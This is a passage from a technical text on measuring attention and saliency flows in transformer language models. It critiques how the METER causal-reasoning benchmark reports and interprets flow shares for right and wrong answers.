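$$M_{j\leftarrow i}=\frac{1}{n_i\,n_j}\;\sum_{t\text{ in step }j}\;\;\sum_{k\text{ in step }i}\tilde s_{t\leftarrow k}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in step $i$. The result is a small table with one entry for each pair of steps, which is much easier to read than a table of thousands of tokens.

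Row normalization removes the effect of the model's confidence, but it gives every row the same weight, so a comma that the model was almost certain to write counts as much as the number that decided the answer. For very confident predictions, the tiny constant can matter. If a row's scores add up to only $10^{-8}$, the normalized row adds up to 0.5 instead of 1.

The values in the table also depend on length. A row at position $t$ has $t$ entries that add up to one, so they average $1/t$, which is 0.005 at the 200th token and 0.0005 at the 2,000th. Later steps therefore have lower values on average, whatever the model does.

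Averaging over the sending step adds another length effect. A step that supplies 40% of a row's total gets a value of 0.02 if it has 20 tokens, but only 0.004 if it has 100. Multiplying $M_{j\leftarrow i}$ by the length of step $i$ removes this effect. The product is the share of step $j$'s total that comes from step $i$, and these shares add up to one if the steps cover the whole text.

In shallow layers, wrong answers had a stronger flow from each reasoning step to itself. Xu and colleagues interpret this as too much focus on the text just written, but shorter steps would also raise the value. If tokens take half their total from their own step, the value is 0.025 for steps of 20 tokens and 0.0125 for steps of 40. The paper compared right and wrong answers to the same prompts, which controls for the question but not for step length. Comparing shares of the total instead would remove this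 effect.

Adding text to a prompt can distort normalized scores in a similar way. *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) treats sentences as segments and measures the flow between them as Llama-2-13B-Chat solves logic problems made up of short premises. In the first five layers, the flow from the premise where the proof starts to the first sentence of the model's reasoning was 0.335 when the premises were in order, 0.205 when they were shuffled and 0.078 when irrelevant premises were added.

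The scores were normalized for each generated sentence. If that means they add up to one over the premises, adding premises lowers the share of each one. An equal split gives 0.2 with five premises and 0.05 with twenty, so the added premises would explain part of the drop to 0.078. The drop to 0.205 is better evidence that the model had trouble finding the starting point, because shuffling doesn't change the number of premises.

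### METER's values are shares

The formula in METER is a plain mean, but the published values have clearly gone through a further division. For Qwen3-4B's correct answers to discovery questions, which ask about a cause or effect stated in the passage, the five flows are

$$0.1690+0.0945+0.2508+0.4685+0.0173=1.0001$$

The paper prints 36 such columns for three models, and 35 of them add up to one within rounding. The exception is the column for Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if a past event had been different. It adds up to 0.9731, probably because of a misprint. Plain means of saliency scores have no reason to add up to one, so the values must be flow shares:

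$$\text{share}(X\to Y)=\frac{S(X\to Y)}{\text{sum of all five flows}}$$

It would be easy to read 0.1690 as meaning that 17% of the total influence ran from the evidence to the option. But it is 17% of the sum of five averages, and these averages cover very different numbers of pairs. Multiplying each by its number of pairs gives a rough idea of the shares that sums would produce:

| Flow | Share of the five means | Share of the summed scores |
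|---|---|---|
| Evidence → option | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Non-evidence → option | 9.5% | 26.4% |
| Question → option | 25.1% | 6.1% |
| Option → answer position | 46.9% | 0.6% |
| Remaining pairs | 1.7% | 64.2% |

The flow from the option to the answer position has the largest mean and the smallest sum. It has only 18 pairs, but all of them end at the position where the model computes the answer.

The mean scores don't justify Li and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the consistently low flow from the non-evidence, that irrelevant background interferes very little. A typical non-evidence token has more than half the score of a typical evidence token, and non-evidence tokens are far more numerous. In a passage of 229 tokens, more than 82 would have to be evidence for the evidence to have the larger total score. The many small contributions from the non-evidence may still cancel out, but only signed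 products could show that.

Shares also depend on each other. Suppose the raw flows are 2 from evidence to option, 1 from non-evidence, 3 from the question, 4 from the option to the answer position and almost 0 for the rest. The evidence share is 0.2. If the flow from the option to the answer position doubles to 8, the evidence share falls to about 0.14, even though the evidence flow has not changed. A lower evidence share in one group of answers, or in one model, can therefore come from an increase in another flow.

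In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues repeated the evidence as a separate part of the prompt. The evidence share rose and the question share fell for all three models and all three types of question. The question share could have fallen even if the models used the question just as much, because a rise in other flows would also lower it.

The ratio between two flows is more informative because their common denominator cancels, at least approximately. For Qwen3-4B on discovery questions, the evidence share rose from 0.1422 to 0.1481, but the share from the rest of the passage rose faster, so the ratio of the first to the second fell from 1.49 to 1.43. This ratio rose in the other eight comparisons, which supports the paper's conclusion that repeating the evidence strengthened its flow.

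The paper doesn't specify whether the division came before or after averaging over layers, and the order can change the result considerably. For example, suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the flow from evidence to option is 6 and the flow from option to answer position is 2. In the second, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing within each layer gives evidence shares of 0.75 and 0.1, which average 0.43. Averaging the raw flows first gives a share of 0.68, because the first layer's much higher scores dominate the average.

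Dividing within each layer gives full weight even to layers where the scores are uninformative. In the last layer, the flows into the option are zero by construction, so the flow from the option to the answer position gets nearly the whole share. In a 36-layer model, this layer alone would add almost 0.03 to that flow's average. An analyst should report the raw means as well as the shares, and state whether the averaging or the division came first.

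### Errors and their direction

If the options come before the passage and the question, the causal mask makes all three flows into the selected option zero. The model may still use the evidence, since the answer position can attend to it directly. When the flows are expressed as shares of their total, these zeros also inflate the other shares. If the last two flows in the table above kept their values, the share of the flow from option to answer position would rise from 0.47 to 0.96.

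Swapping rows and columns in the code also produces an exact zero. This mistake is easy to make because papers differ in their notation. In Wang and colleagues' paper, $I_l(i,j)$ is the flow from $j$ to $i$, but in *Concise and Organized Perception* it is the flow from $i$ to $j$.

If the question comes before the passage, the evidence tokens can take in information from the question and pass it on to the option. The metric counts this as flow from the evidence, so the evidence flow can rise even if the model uses the passage no more than it would with the passage first.

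**Loosely marked evidence.** Marking too much text as evidence lowers the mean flow from the evidence. If 12 evidence tokens have a mean score of 0.05 and the annotator adds 12 neighbouring tokens with a mean of 0.01, the flow falls to 0.03. If the annotator instead leaves six of the 12 evidence tokens in the non-evidence, the evidence flow may stay at 0.05, but the non-evidence flow rises by about a tenth. When flows are sums instead of means, adding the neighbouring tokens raises the evidence flow slightly, and leaving out the six evidence tokens cuts it in half. An analyst who compares types of question should therefore check that their evidence spans are similar in length.

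One way to test the marking is to move the boundaries by a few tokens and recompute the flows. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on StepFlow, their method of adjusting a model's attention and internal vectors while it reasons. Moving the step boundaries by three tokens lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by at most 0.8 percentage points in three models. This shows that the method tolerates small boundary errors, but accuracy is a coarse measure, and the flows could have changed more.

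**Template tokens.** Labels such as "Choices:" or the letter "B" can carry a lot of information in few tokens. Suppose each of the 18 tokens in option B's text has a score of 0.02 towards the answer position, and the letter B has a score of 1 because the model has to output it. Counting the letter as part of the option raises the flow from 0.02 to 0.07. The letter can also lower the flow from evidence to option, since it comes before the option's text and may take little information from the passage.

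Wang and colleagues found that template tokens affect the model's output. When they replaced the labelled examples in a prompt with only the stored internal vectors of the label words, the model tended to produce common words such as "the" instead of a label. The method worked only when they also kept the vectors for formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Template tokens are therefore best treated as a separate segment.

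**Averages over layers** can hide opposite trends. Suppose the flow from evidence to option is 0.5 in the early layers and 0.1 in the late ones for right answers, and the reverse for wrong answers. Both average 0.3, so the table would show no difference. Averaging usually makes flows look more alike than they are. The risk is real here because Wang and colleagues found that one of their flows declined over the layers while another grew.

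Reporting early and late layers separately helps, but there is no standard boundary between them. Liu, Yan and colleagues use the first and last five layers, and Xu and colleagues use the bottom and top quarter. Wang and colleagues count layers from about the midpoint onward as deep, while Li and colleagues treat layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B as shallow. In a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-4B, "shallow" could mean the first 5, 9, 18 or 24 layers. Plotting every layer avoids having to choose a boundary.

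## Deciding what a flow from evidence to answer means

Papers use the word "flow" for at least four different things, and the same prompt can have a low value for one and a high value for another. So a low flow from the evidence to the selected option in the finished table doesn't by itself show that the model didn't use the evidence.

### Four meanings of flow

| Claim about the permit sentence | Measure that tests it |
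|---|---|
| Option B's tokens direct much of their attention to it | Attention weights |
| The loss is sensitive to the messages from it to option B | Saliency score |
| The answer needs the connection from it to option B | Attention blocking |
| Its content reaches the answer position, by whatever route | Measures that follow whole routes; removing or replacing the sentence |

Attention is high but sensitivity is low at attention sinks, which get large weights but pass on short message vectors. Sensitivity can also be high for a connection the answer doesn't need, if the evidence reaches the answer by two routes. Suppose the evidence adds 3 points to the logit difference between B and A through option B's tokens and another 3 through the question's tokens, while everything else in the prompt subtracts 2. The difference is 4, so the model answers B. Blocking either connection leaves a difference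 of 1, and the answer is still B. Blocking both leaves −2, and the answer changes to A. The answer therefore depends on the evidence but not on either connection alone, although a score based on the logit difference would be high for both.

Gradient saturation can have the opposite effect, so that a connection the answer does need scores close to zero.

### Direct and indirect routes

In METER's prompts, the question comes after the passage, so the question's tokens can take in content from the permit sentence and pass it on. The graph below shows the possible routes. Each number is an invented value for the share of the receiving segment's content that comes from the sending segment.

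```
Evidence ──────────── 0.05 ────────────► Answer position
  │  │                                      ▲       ▲
  │  └── 0.30 ──► Question ───── 0.50 ──────┘       │
  │                  │                              │
  │                 0.30                            │
  │                  ▼                              │
  └───── 0.10 ──► Option B ───── 0.40 ──────────────┘
```

Multiplying the shares along a route gives the part of the answer position's content that arrives that way:

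| Route from the evidence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the answer position | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Through option B | 0.10 × 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Through the question | 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Through the question, then option B | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.036 |
| All routes | | 0.276 |

More than a quarter of the content at the answer position comes from the evidence, but only 0.04 arrives by the route that starts with the evidence→option flow. An analyst who looked only at the flows into option B would find 0.10 from the evidence and 0.30 from the question, and might conclude that the model made little use of the passage.

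The strongest route would barely show up in METER's five flows, because both of its connections are included only in the average over all remaining pairs. This weakens Li and colleagues' inference that models with a low evidence flow rely on their own knowledge instead.

Indirect routes occur in practice. *From Senses to Decisions* found one through the question in its audio-visual model, and Wang and colleagues describe another, from example texts to label words to the answer position. To test the second step, from label words to answer position, they checked whether the answer position's attention to the label words predicted which label the model would choose. In the deep layers of two models, the area under the ROC curve came close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This correlation fits the proposed route but doesn't prove that the answer needed it.

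### Why a deep-layer token no longer stands for one word

Segment flows label each message by the position it comes from. In the first layer, the vector at "concert" in the question represents that word and perhaps its position. By layer 20, it may also contain information about permits, but a message from it still counts as flow from the question.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT on 408 pairs of sentences. For each vector in each layer, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, then divided the length of each token's gradient by the sum of all the lengths to get that token's share. The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30%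 of positions.

Even so, a trained linear map followed by a closest-match search within the same input recovered the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. So a vector can still identify its own word although most of its content depends on other tokens. These percentages don't carry over directly to Qwen or Llama, because BERT has no causal mask and every token can draw on the text before and after it. But mixing in BERT was also mostly local, with the closest neighbours contributing the most. If the same holds in a causal model, the content of the permit sentence would spread first to the tokens just after it, which METER counts as non-evidence.

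*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) makes the same point about gradient scores, which correspond to input tokens only at the embeddings, before the first layer. For deeper layers, the paper uses the language-model head, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to estimate which input words each vector represents. It then distributes each vector's score over those words. The paper used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT whose head learned to predict the word at the vector's own position. The head of a model like Qwen predicts the next word, so the same procedure would tend to credit the wrong word.

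Computing gradients at the embeddings avoids the problem. To first order, these gradients cover every route from a token to the answer, but they don't show which route the information took.

### Attention rollout and maximum flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout applies the multiplication from the small graph to the whole network. Let $W_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents what each token keeps of its own vector in the residual stream:

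$$A_l=\tfrac12W_l+\tfrac12I,\qquad R_l=A_lR_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

After the last layer, the answer position's row in $R_l$ gives each input token's share. The method assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer, that all value vectors matter equally, and that the feed-forward blocks don't change the shares.

Their other method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe, and computes the maximum flow from one token to another. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states the two conditions formally. The flow $f$ through a connection cannot exceed its capacity $c$, and every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives:

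$$f(u,v)\le c(u,v),\qquad \sum_u f(u,v)=\sum_w f(v,w)$$

In the small graph, the maximum flow from the evidence to the answer position is $0.05+0.10+0.30=0.45$, because the later connections don't limit it. The products gave 0.276. Maximum flow measures how much could get through if no other source used the connections, so the values for different sources don't add up to one and are not shares of the answer. Maximum flow is also slow to compute. Its worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the prompt length, so doubling the prompt multiplies that time by 16.

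Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and maximum flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for maximum flow. On a sentiment task with a pretrained model, they compared the methods with input gradients instead, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14. The higher correlations on the verb task may therefore be due in large part to the small model and to a task in which one noun determines the answer.

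Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that with one, both methods favour early tokens. For example, suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After two layers of rollout, the third token's share from the first token is 0.32 and its share from the second is 0.24, although it gave both the same attention weight. After 36 layers, the share from the first token is more than 99.9%, because the first token can attend only to itself and any share that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying either method to a model with a causal mask.

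*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but takes the capacities from an "information tensor", which has one table of token pairs per layer. The choice of capacities matters because attention weights leave out what each token passes on.

### From attention weights to messages

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector that attention actually moves. For one head, this is

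$$\left\|A_h(i,j)\,f_h(x_j)\right\|,\qquad f_h(x_j)=v^h_jW^h_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$ as it enters the layer. They compared these lengths with plain attention weights in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator token got very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Frequent words also had shorter vectors, while their attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency.

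The length measures how much content moved from one token to another in one layer, but not whether it affected the answer or where it went in later layers.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, follow the messages through the whole network. After an attention block, the vector at a token is a sum $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$ of the token's previous vector and all incoming messages, one per head and source token. They rate each part by how close it is to the sum:

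$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\|y\|_1-\|z_j-y\|_1,\;0\big),\qquad \text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\text{proximity}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k\text{proximity}(z_k,y)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the previous vector is $(2,1)$, the message from the evidence is $(2,-1)$ and a message from elsewhere is $(-1,1)$. Their sum is $(3,1)$. Their distances from the sum are 1, 3 and 4, so their proximities are 3, 1 and 0, and their importances are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

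The algorithm starts at the top of the residual stream at the answer position. It keeps every incoming connection whose importance exceeds a threshold, follows those connections down to the tokens they come from, and repeats until it reaches the input. This needs one forward pass and no gradients. On a set of 50 sentences, the method took 5 seconds, while an automated search based on patching (replacing internal vectors with ones from a contrasting prompt) took 8 minutes.

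On two tasks that others had analysed in GPT-2 small, the routes contained the attention heads known from patching, along with heads that are active for almost any text. These general heads largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches to compare language models across languages, likewise reports that information flow routes tend to find more general components and larger circuits. The method has the advantage of not needing matched pairs of prompts.

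For the Godflesh prompt, the routes could show whether information from the permit sentence reaches the answer position through the question. However, the importance formula contains no loss, so a route shows what contributed to the final vector, not what made B more likely than A. The threshold can also remove a segment whose influence is spread across many small contributions.

### Tracing flow backwards from the answer

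*How Does Reasoning Flow?* applies the idea of routes to written reasoning. Its authors average the attention weights over layers and heads to get a single weight $W_{ik}$ from each token $i$ to each later token $k$. Working backwards from the answer, they compute how much of each token's influence can reach it, and rescale the weights accordingly:

$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

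with $h$ set to 1 at the end of every route. In the small graph, $h$ is 0.40 for option B, $0.50+0.30\times0.40=0.62$ for the question and 0.276 for the evidence, the same total as before. The rescaled weights show that 67% of the evidence's influence on the answer goes to the question first, 18% goes straight to the answer position and 14% goes to option B first.

The paper then starts with one unit of flow, divided equally among the tokens of the problem, and records how much passes through each token of the reasoning. It tests these values by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B-Base solves mathematics problems again. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when the blocked tokens had high flow, 29.5% when they were chosen at random and 14.9% when they had low flow. Punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols tended to have high flow, while nouns and verbs tended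 to have low flow, which is another sign that content moves away from the word it came from.

The result supports the method for finding important tokens in the reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depended on the prompt. The rescaled weights leaving each token always add up to one, so the whole unit of flow reaches the answer even if the model barely used the problem. The values of $h$ before rescaling come closer to measuring that dependence.

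Averaging over layers can also produce routes that information can't follow within a prompt. A route might combine a connection from evidence to question in layer 30 with one from question to answer position in layer 5, but information can't return to an earlier layer. It can when the model writes out its reasoning, because each word it writes is fed back in at the first layer. The paper claims only that attention provides a useful graph, not that it fully explains reasoning.

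### Integrating gradients over attention

All the route methods so far work without gradients, so none of them measures the effect on a particular option. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, keep the gradient but compute it at many points instead of one. They scale all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values and average the gradients along the way:

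$$\text{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{A_h}{m}\odot\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial F(\tfrac{k}{m}A)}{\partial A_h}$$

$F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of a label, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $m$ is 20 in their experiments.

This helps with gradient saturation. In the earlier example of a confident answer, removing the evidence raised the loss by 0.43, but a single gradient gave an estimate of only 0.04. Scaling the evidence's contribution up in 20 steps and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.39. With enough steps, the scores for a layer add up to the difference between the output with attention and the output without it.

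Hao and colleagues tested their scores on BERT by removing attention heads, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The results were mostly similar to those of the single-gradient ranking by Michel and colleagues. On a task with three labels, however, the model kept about 60% accuracy with a tenth of its heads, compared with about 40% under the single-gradient ranking. Hao and colleagues' method takes more computing time, requiring 720 backward passes to treat a 36-layer model one layer at a time.

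The starting point can also be questioned. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that removing the attention under study does not leave the model in a neutral state, because other heads and the residual stream can remain active. The output at the starting point may already favour one option, which can shift the scores. The attention weights along the path also sum to less than one, which never happens when the model runs normally.

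### What the absolute value hides

Integrated attention gradients can be positive or negative, so they distinguish support from opposition, whereas the saliency score discards the sign. Suppose the model wrongly chooses A, the drum machine, and the analyst uses the loss for A. A message from the drum-machine sentence with a product of −0.5 supports A, and one from the permit sentence with a product of +0.5 opposes it. Both score 0.5, so the table shows a strong flow from the permit sentence to A even though that evidence counted against A.

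METER makes such cases likely, because one of the wrong options in each set contradicts the passage or the question. An analyst can separate the two by averaging the negative and positive products on their own. With $p_{ij}$ for the signed product and $C$ for the set of token pairs between the two segments:

$$S_{\text{for}}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{(i,j)\in C}\max(-p_{ij},0),\qquad S_{\text{against}}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{(i,j)\in C}\max(p_{ij},0)$$

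The two add up to the usual segment flow, provided the absolute value is outside the sum over heads.

Some other methods discard evidence against the chosen option instead of counting it as support, so it can disappear from the results. Hou and Castanon set negative scores to zero, and the proximity formula gives zero to a message that points away from the sum. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), an overview of methods that followed rollout, describes a method that combines relevance scores with gradients and removes negative contributions at each step. Attention weights and vector lengths have no sign, so they don't distinguish evidence for an option from evidence against it.

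### Using evidence and using it correctly

Even a strong flow that clearly supports the selected option doesn't mean that the model understood the evidence. In the Godflesh example, option D mentions the same concert and permits as the evidence but reverses cause and effect. A model that chose D because of the permit sentence would still have a high evidence flow.

METER's experiment with repeated evidence suggests that this happens. The evidence's flow share and the accuracy of the answers both rose for all three models. Across the three question types, errors based on irrelevant facts fell from 505 to 443, but errors that reversed cause and effect rose from 164 to 238. These reversal errors increased in all nine combinations of model and question type. Li and colleagues suspect that the repetition drew the models' attention to the words in the evidence rather than to their causal order.

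Another example in METER concerns a boxing match that the referee stopped after a standing count, a pause in which he checks whether a boxer can continue. In the correct option, the reason is that the challenger could not recover from the knockdowns. Gemini 3 Flash chose the option with the referee's decision after the count as the reason, with the explanation that this option was more precise about the immediate cause. The answer clearly drew on the passage, but it gave a step in the procedure as the underlying cause.

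To test whether a model uses the causal direction, one can reverse it in the evidence while keeping the words nearly the same. If missing the first concert leads to permit issues in the rewritten passage, a model that uses the direction correctly should now favour D over B. A model that only matches words would be unlikely to switch.

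## Reading the scores of correct and wrong answers

Researchers often compute segment flows separately for right and wrong answers and use the difference to explain a model's mistakes. METER is a good case to examine because Li and colleagues publish the flows for both groups and sort the mistakes by type.

### Three questions about each passage

Each passage in METER has a discovery question, an intervention question and a counterfactual question. The three types follow Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks causal questions by how far they go beyond the observed facts. One passage in the appendix is about Aimery of Cyprus, who may have taken the title of king around the spring of 1196. The Pope called him king in a letter that December and set up a Catholic archdiocese, whose clergy seized the property and income of the Greek Orthodox bishops.

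The discovery question is why Aimery adopted the title. The intervention question is what will happen if the Pope makes the new clergy share their income with the Greek bishops. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if the Pope had addressed Aimery only as "Lord of Cyprus".

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions and most of the options, and human annotators edited and filtered them. In discovery questions, the correct option restates a cause or effect given in the passage. In the other two types, the correct option is an outcome that Gemini predicted from the passage, so the passage doesn't contain it.

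Qwen3-4B chose the correct option for 87.0% of the discovery questions, 53.5% of the intervention questions and 43.3% of the counterfactual questions. Five students who answered a sample of 100 scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%. On the 500 instances with hand-marked evidence, Qwen3-4B had these flow shares, averaged over layers:

| Flow | Discovery: right | Discovery: wrong | Intervention: right | Intervention: wrong | Counterfactual: right | Counterfactual: wrong |
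|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence → option | 0.1690 | 0.1247 | 0.1144 | 0.0936 | 0.1095 | 0.0988 |
| Non-evidence → option | 0.0945 | 0.1262 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 | 0.0805 | 0.0884 |
| Question → option | 0.2508 | 0.2163 | 0.2657 | 0.2378 | 0.2666 | 0.2281 |
| Option → answer position | 0.4685 | 0.4941 | 0.5039 | 0.5457 | 0.5071 | 0.5452 |
| Remaining pairs | 0.0173 | 0.0387 | 0.0302 | 0.0371 | 0.0363 | 0.0395 |

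The evidence share is lower for wrong answers in all three types of question. Only in discovery questions does the non-evidence share rise by much. Li and colleagues connect these numbers with the kinds of wrong option that Qwen3-4B chose on the full benchmark:

| Wrong option | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 55% | 27% | 24% |
| Unfounded claim | 22% | 39% | 37% |
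| Contradiction | 6% | 21% | 34% |
| Reversed cause and effect | 17% | 13% | 5% |

Picking at random among the four wrong options would put about 25% in every cell. The 55% for irrelevant facts is therefore a clear preference, and Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant details distracted the model in discovery questions. In the harder questions, they find that the model relied little on either part of the passage, whether its answer was right or wrong. They suggest that it worked mainly from the question and its own knowledge, which would explain why it chose so many unfounded and contradictory options.

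### Did the model neglect the passage?

Reliance on the passage was lower in the harder questions, but Li and colleagues' description of it as negligible is too strong. The evidence share for right answers to intervention questions was 0.1144, about two thirds of the value for discovery questions. A typical evidence token had 1.33 times the score of a typical non-evidence token in intervention questions, compared with 1.36 times in counterfactual questions and 1.79 times in discovery questions.

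The wording of the options could explain much of this drop. In the Godflesh question, the correct option repeats "permit issues" from the evidence, so its tokens can match tokens in the passage. In the intervention question about Cyprus, the correct option is that the new clergy will use the payments to pressure the Greek bishops into accepting their authority, but the passage never mentions such pressure. This option's words have less to match, so the flow from evidence to option would probably be weaker even in a model that used the passage well.

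Another possible explanation is that information from the evidence reaches the answer indirectly, through the question. The intervention question mentions the clergy, their income and the Greek bishops, so its tokens can carry information from the passage about all three. A model that worked this way would have a low evidence share and a high question share, the pattern Li and colleagues interpret as neglect. Their masking test doesn't show which explanation is right, because it blocked only the connection from evidence to option.

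Because the values are shares, the evidence share also depends on the flow from the option to the answer position, which is higher for wrong answers in every type of question. Dividing the evidence flow by the sum of the three flows into the option removes this effect:

| Evidence as a share of the three flows into the option | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 32.9% | 26.7% |
| Intervention | 24.6% | 22.4% |
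| Counterfactual | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The difference for discovery questions remains, but the one for counterfactual questions almost disappears. So the published drop from 0.1095 to 0.0988 comes almost entirely from the stronger flow out of the option. It doesn't mean that the option drew less on the evidence relative to the question and the rest of the passage.

Some errors may also come from ambiguous questions rather than neglect of the text. In the intervention question about Cyprus, one wrong option is that the local population will revolt in support of the Greek bishops. The passage seems to support this at least as much as it supports the prediction about pressure. A model that used the whole passage could still choose the revolt, and METER would count this as a mistake. The students' score of 92.8% suggests that most intervention questions are clearer than this one, but the students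 answered only 100 of them.

### How wrong answers differ from right ones

A wrong answer selects a different option from a right one, so the text that receives three of the five flows also differs. Over half of the wrong answers to discovery questions select an irrelevant fact, whose words match the non-evidence. The higher non-evidence share could therefore come from the wording of that option, regardless of why the model chose it.

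If the other wrong options had the same non-evidence share as the correct ones, 0.0945, the irrelevant facts would need to average roughly 0.152 for this explanation to account for the published 0.1262. That seems plausible for text that restates part of the non-evidence.

To test whether distraction explains a mistake, an analyst can compute the flows into all five options in every prompt, using the loss for each option's own letter. If the flow from the non-evidence to the irrelevant fact is just as strong when the model answers correctly, that flow cannot explain the mistake. A stronger flow in the prompts where the model chose the irrelevant fact would support the distraction explanation.

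The model is probably also less sure of its wrong answers, and lower confidence means higher raw scores. There is a hint of this effect in a separate METER table, where Li and colleagues report flow shares for all answers together. For counterfactual questions, the evidence share is 0.1003, much closer to the value for wrong answers than to that for right answers. Four of the five flows fit a weighted average in which wrong answers count for about 86%, although only 55% of the answers were wrong.

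This would happen if the researchers averaged the raw scores before dividing, and wrong answers had raw scores about five times as high as right ones. Lower confidence on wrong answers could cause such a gap, and so could computing the loss on the correct letter for every prompt. Either way, prompts with higher raw scores would also count for more within each group. The column for right answers would then mostly describe the prompts on which the model was less certain, even if it answered most questions with near certainty.

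The answer key can also be wrong. For the discovery question about Cyprus, METER gives the Pope's letter as the reason Aimery adopted the title, but the letter dates from December and he adopted the title around April or May. The passage uses "because" to explain why historians think he had the title by then, not why he adopted it. METER classifies another option, that Aimery's title led the Pope to call him king, as a reversal of cause and effect, although its order is more sensible. A model that understood the passage could choose that option and have its answer counted as wrong. Such cases blur the difference between the groups of correct and wrong answers, and they matter most where wrong answers are rare.

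**Sampling error.** The paper gives no error bars for the flows. Its error counts imply about 413 right and 87 wrong answers for discovery questions, and 225 right and 275 wrong for counterfactual questions. Suppose the evidence share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the difference between right and wrong answers is then

$$0.1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{413}+\tfrac{1}{87}}\approx0.012\quad\text{(discovery)},\qquad 0.1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{225}+\tfrac{1}{275}}\approx0.009\quad\text{(counterfactual)}$$

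The drop of 0.044 for discovery questions would be almost four standard errors, and the drop of 0.011 for counterfactual questions would be only a little more than one. The real standard deviation could be larger or smaller. The evidence share also fell in both other models that Li and colleagues traced, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the other problems remain.

The finding for discovery questions is better supported than the claim that harder questions make the model neglect the passage. On discovery questions, wrong answers had less flow from the evidence by every measure, although the wording of the irrelevant facts may explain part of the difference. The claim about harder questions rests on a comparison between options that repeat different amounts of the passage.

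### Repeating the evidence

When Li and colleagues repeated the evidence in the prompt, they were trying to change the flow and see whether accuracy followed. For Qwen3-4B, the results on the 500 instances without and with the repeated evidence were:

| Question | Evidence share | Accuracy | Reversal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.1422 → 0.1481 | 82.7% → 84.8% | 6 → 11 |
| Intervention | 0.0968 → 0.1080 | 53.4% → 55.2% | 22 → 35 |
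| Counterfactual | 0.1003 → 0.1066 | 45.1% → 46.4% | 11 → 23 |

The larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.6, 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points. The paper's main text gives relative increases of 3%, 2.5% and 4.6%, averaged over three models. A rise from 53.8% to 56.4%, for example, is 2.6 percentage points, or a relative increase of 4.8%.

These effects are small. Qwen3-4B gets 7 to 11 more answers right out of 500. The gain on counterfactual questions is also uncertain, because the paper's error counts for them add up to 275 without the repeated evidence and 278 with it, which would mean a slight loss.

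The rise of 0.006 in the evidence share for discovery questions is also hard to interpret because it is smaller than an unexplained gap between two tables. The baseline share of the flow from option to answer position is 0.5031 here, but 0.4685 and 0.4941 in the table that separates right from wrong answers. Any weighted average of those two numbers would be at least 0.009 below 0.5031, so the tables must differ in their sample, prompt or calculation.

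Even a large rise in both flow and accuracy wouldn't prove that the stronger flow caused the better answers. Repeating a sentence also marks it as important, so the model no longer has to search the passage. A useful control would repeat an equally long piece of text that isn't evidence. The effect sizes don't suggest a close link either, since discovery questions had the smallest rise in evidence share and the largest gain in accuracy.

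The types of error are more informative. In discovery questions, errors from irrelevant facts fell from 48 to 35, which supports the view that the model sometimes failed to find the right sentence. The rise in reversal errors suggests that the model sometimes found the right sentence but still answered incorrectly.

### Patterns shared by right and wrong answers

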